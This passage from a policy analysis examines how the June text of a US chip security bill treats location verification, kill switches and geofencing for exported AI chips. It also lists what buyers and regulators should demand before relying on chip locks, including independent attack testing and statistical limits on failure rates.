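Only the third involves the chip itself, so an exporter might comply without changing its chips. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The allegations about dummy servers and moved serial-number stickers in the Supermicro case suggest this is a serious weakness.

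Huizenga's June text is also weaker in places than the version a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes. The March version would have required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under the June text, Commerce "may" include that duty in its rules.

The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Commerce therefore has no duty to require such a mechanism, but this wording does not prohibit one. The Action Fund goes too far when it quotes similar wording from the bill and concludes that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that barred features able to disable a chip without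 due process, but the June text has no such rule.

Within two years of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to study stronger protections, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips. It could then require them within another two years, which would be as late as December 2030 if the bill became law in December 2026. Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that the bill would have Commerce assess mechanisms that slow a chip down or shut it off. The courts would probably have to decide whether Commerce could then require such a mechanism.

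For cargo theft, the most important limit is that the June text would not apply to chips inside the United States, where the truck robberies described earlier took place. A company that wants a lock for its domestic shipments would have to ask the manufacturer for one, and the text would not prevent the manufacturer from offering it.

### What to demand before relying on a lock

A buyer or regulator should ask for four things before relying on a lock.

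| Demand | A good answer | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Public design | The license format, the checking circuit or code, and the rules for refusing licenses | The lock is safe only while its design stays secret |
| Stated attacker | The attacker's budget, skills, time and number of chips | "Tamper-resistant", with no figures |
| Independent attack tests | Outside testers with the full design, sample chips and freedom to publish | Only the manufacturer's own tests |
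| Recovery plan | Rehearsed steps for outages, wrongful refusals and a stolen signing key | The plan is to replace the chips |

In practice, the first step is to state which attacker the lock must resist, because the tests mean little otherwise. A shipping company may be satisfied with a lock that would cost a gang more to defeat, per chip, than the chip is worth. A regulator worried about a government that seizes a data center needs evidence about attacks on 10,000 chips. Huizenga's text would have Commerce estimate what it would cost to defeat each protection at scale, how much the protection slows the chip, and whether it introduces new vulnerabilities. A private buyer could ask a manufacturer for the same estimates.

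Testers can then put a limit on how often an attack works. If an attack fails *n* times in a row under the same conditions, there is 95% confidence that its success rate is below about

3 / *n*

Testers can show that a voltage glitch succeeds less than 0.01% of the time by trying it 30,000 times without success. At one attempt a second, this takes a little over eight hours, so a manufacturer has no good excuse for not having done it. But the result covers only the glitches that the testers tried, so they need the full design, and several teams should take part.

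Wrongful shutdowns are harder to rule out. Suppose 10,000 locked chips run for three months, a total of 2,500 chip-years, and none of them stops by mistake. The same formula gives an upper limit of 0.12% a year, so there could still be up to 1,200 wrongful shutdowns a year among a million chips. A regulator should therefore expand the requirement in stages and publish the number of shutdowns at each stage.

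The buyer should also see the recovery plan work. The issuer could stop sending licenses to a pilot group of chips, switch to its backup key and restore service before the chips' spare licenses run out. The contract should name a successor in case the issuer goes out of business.
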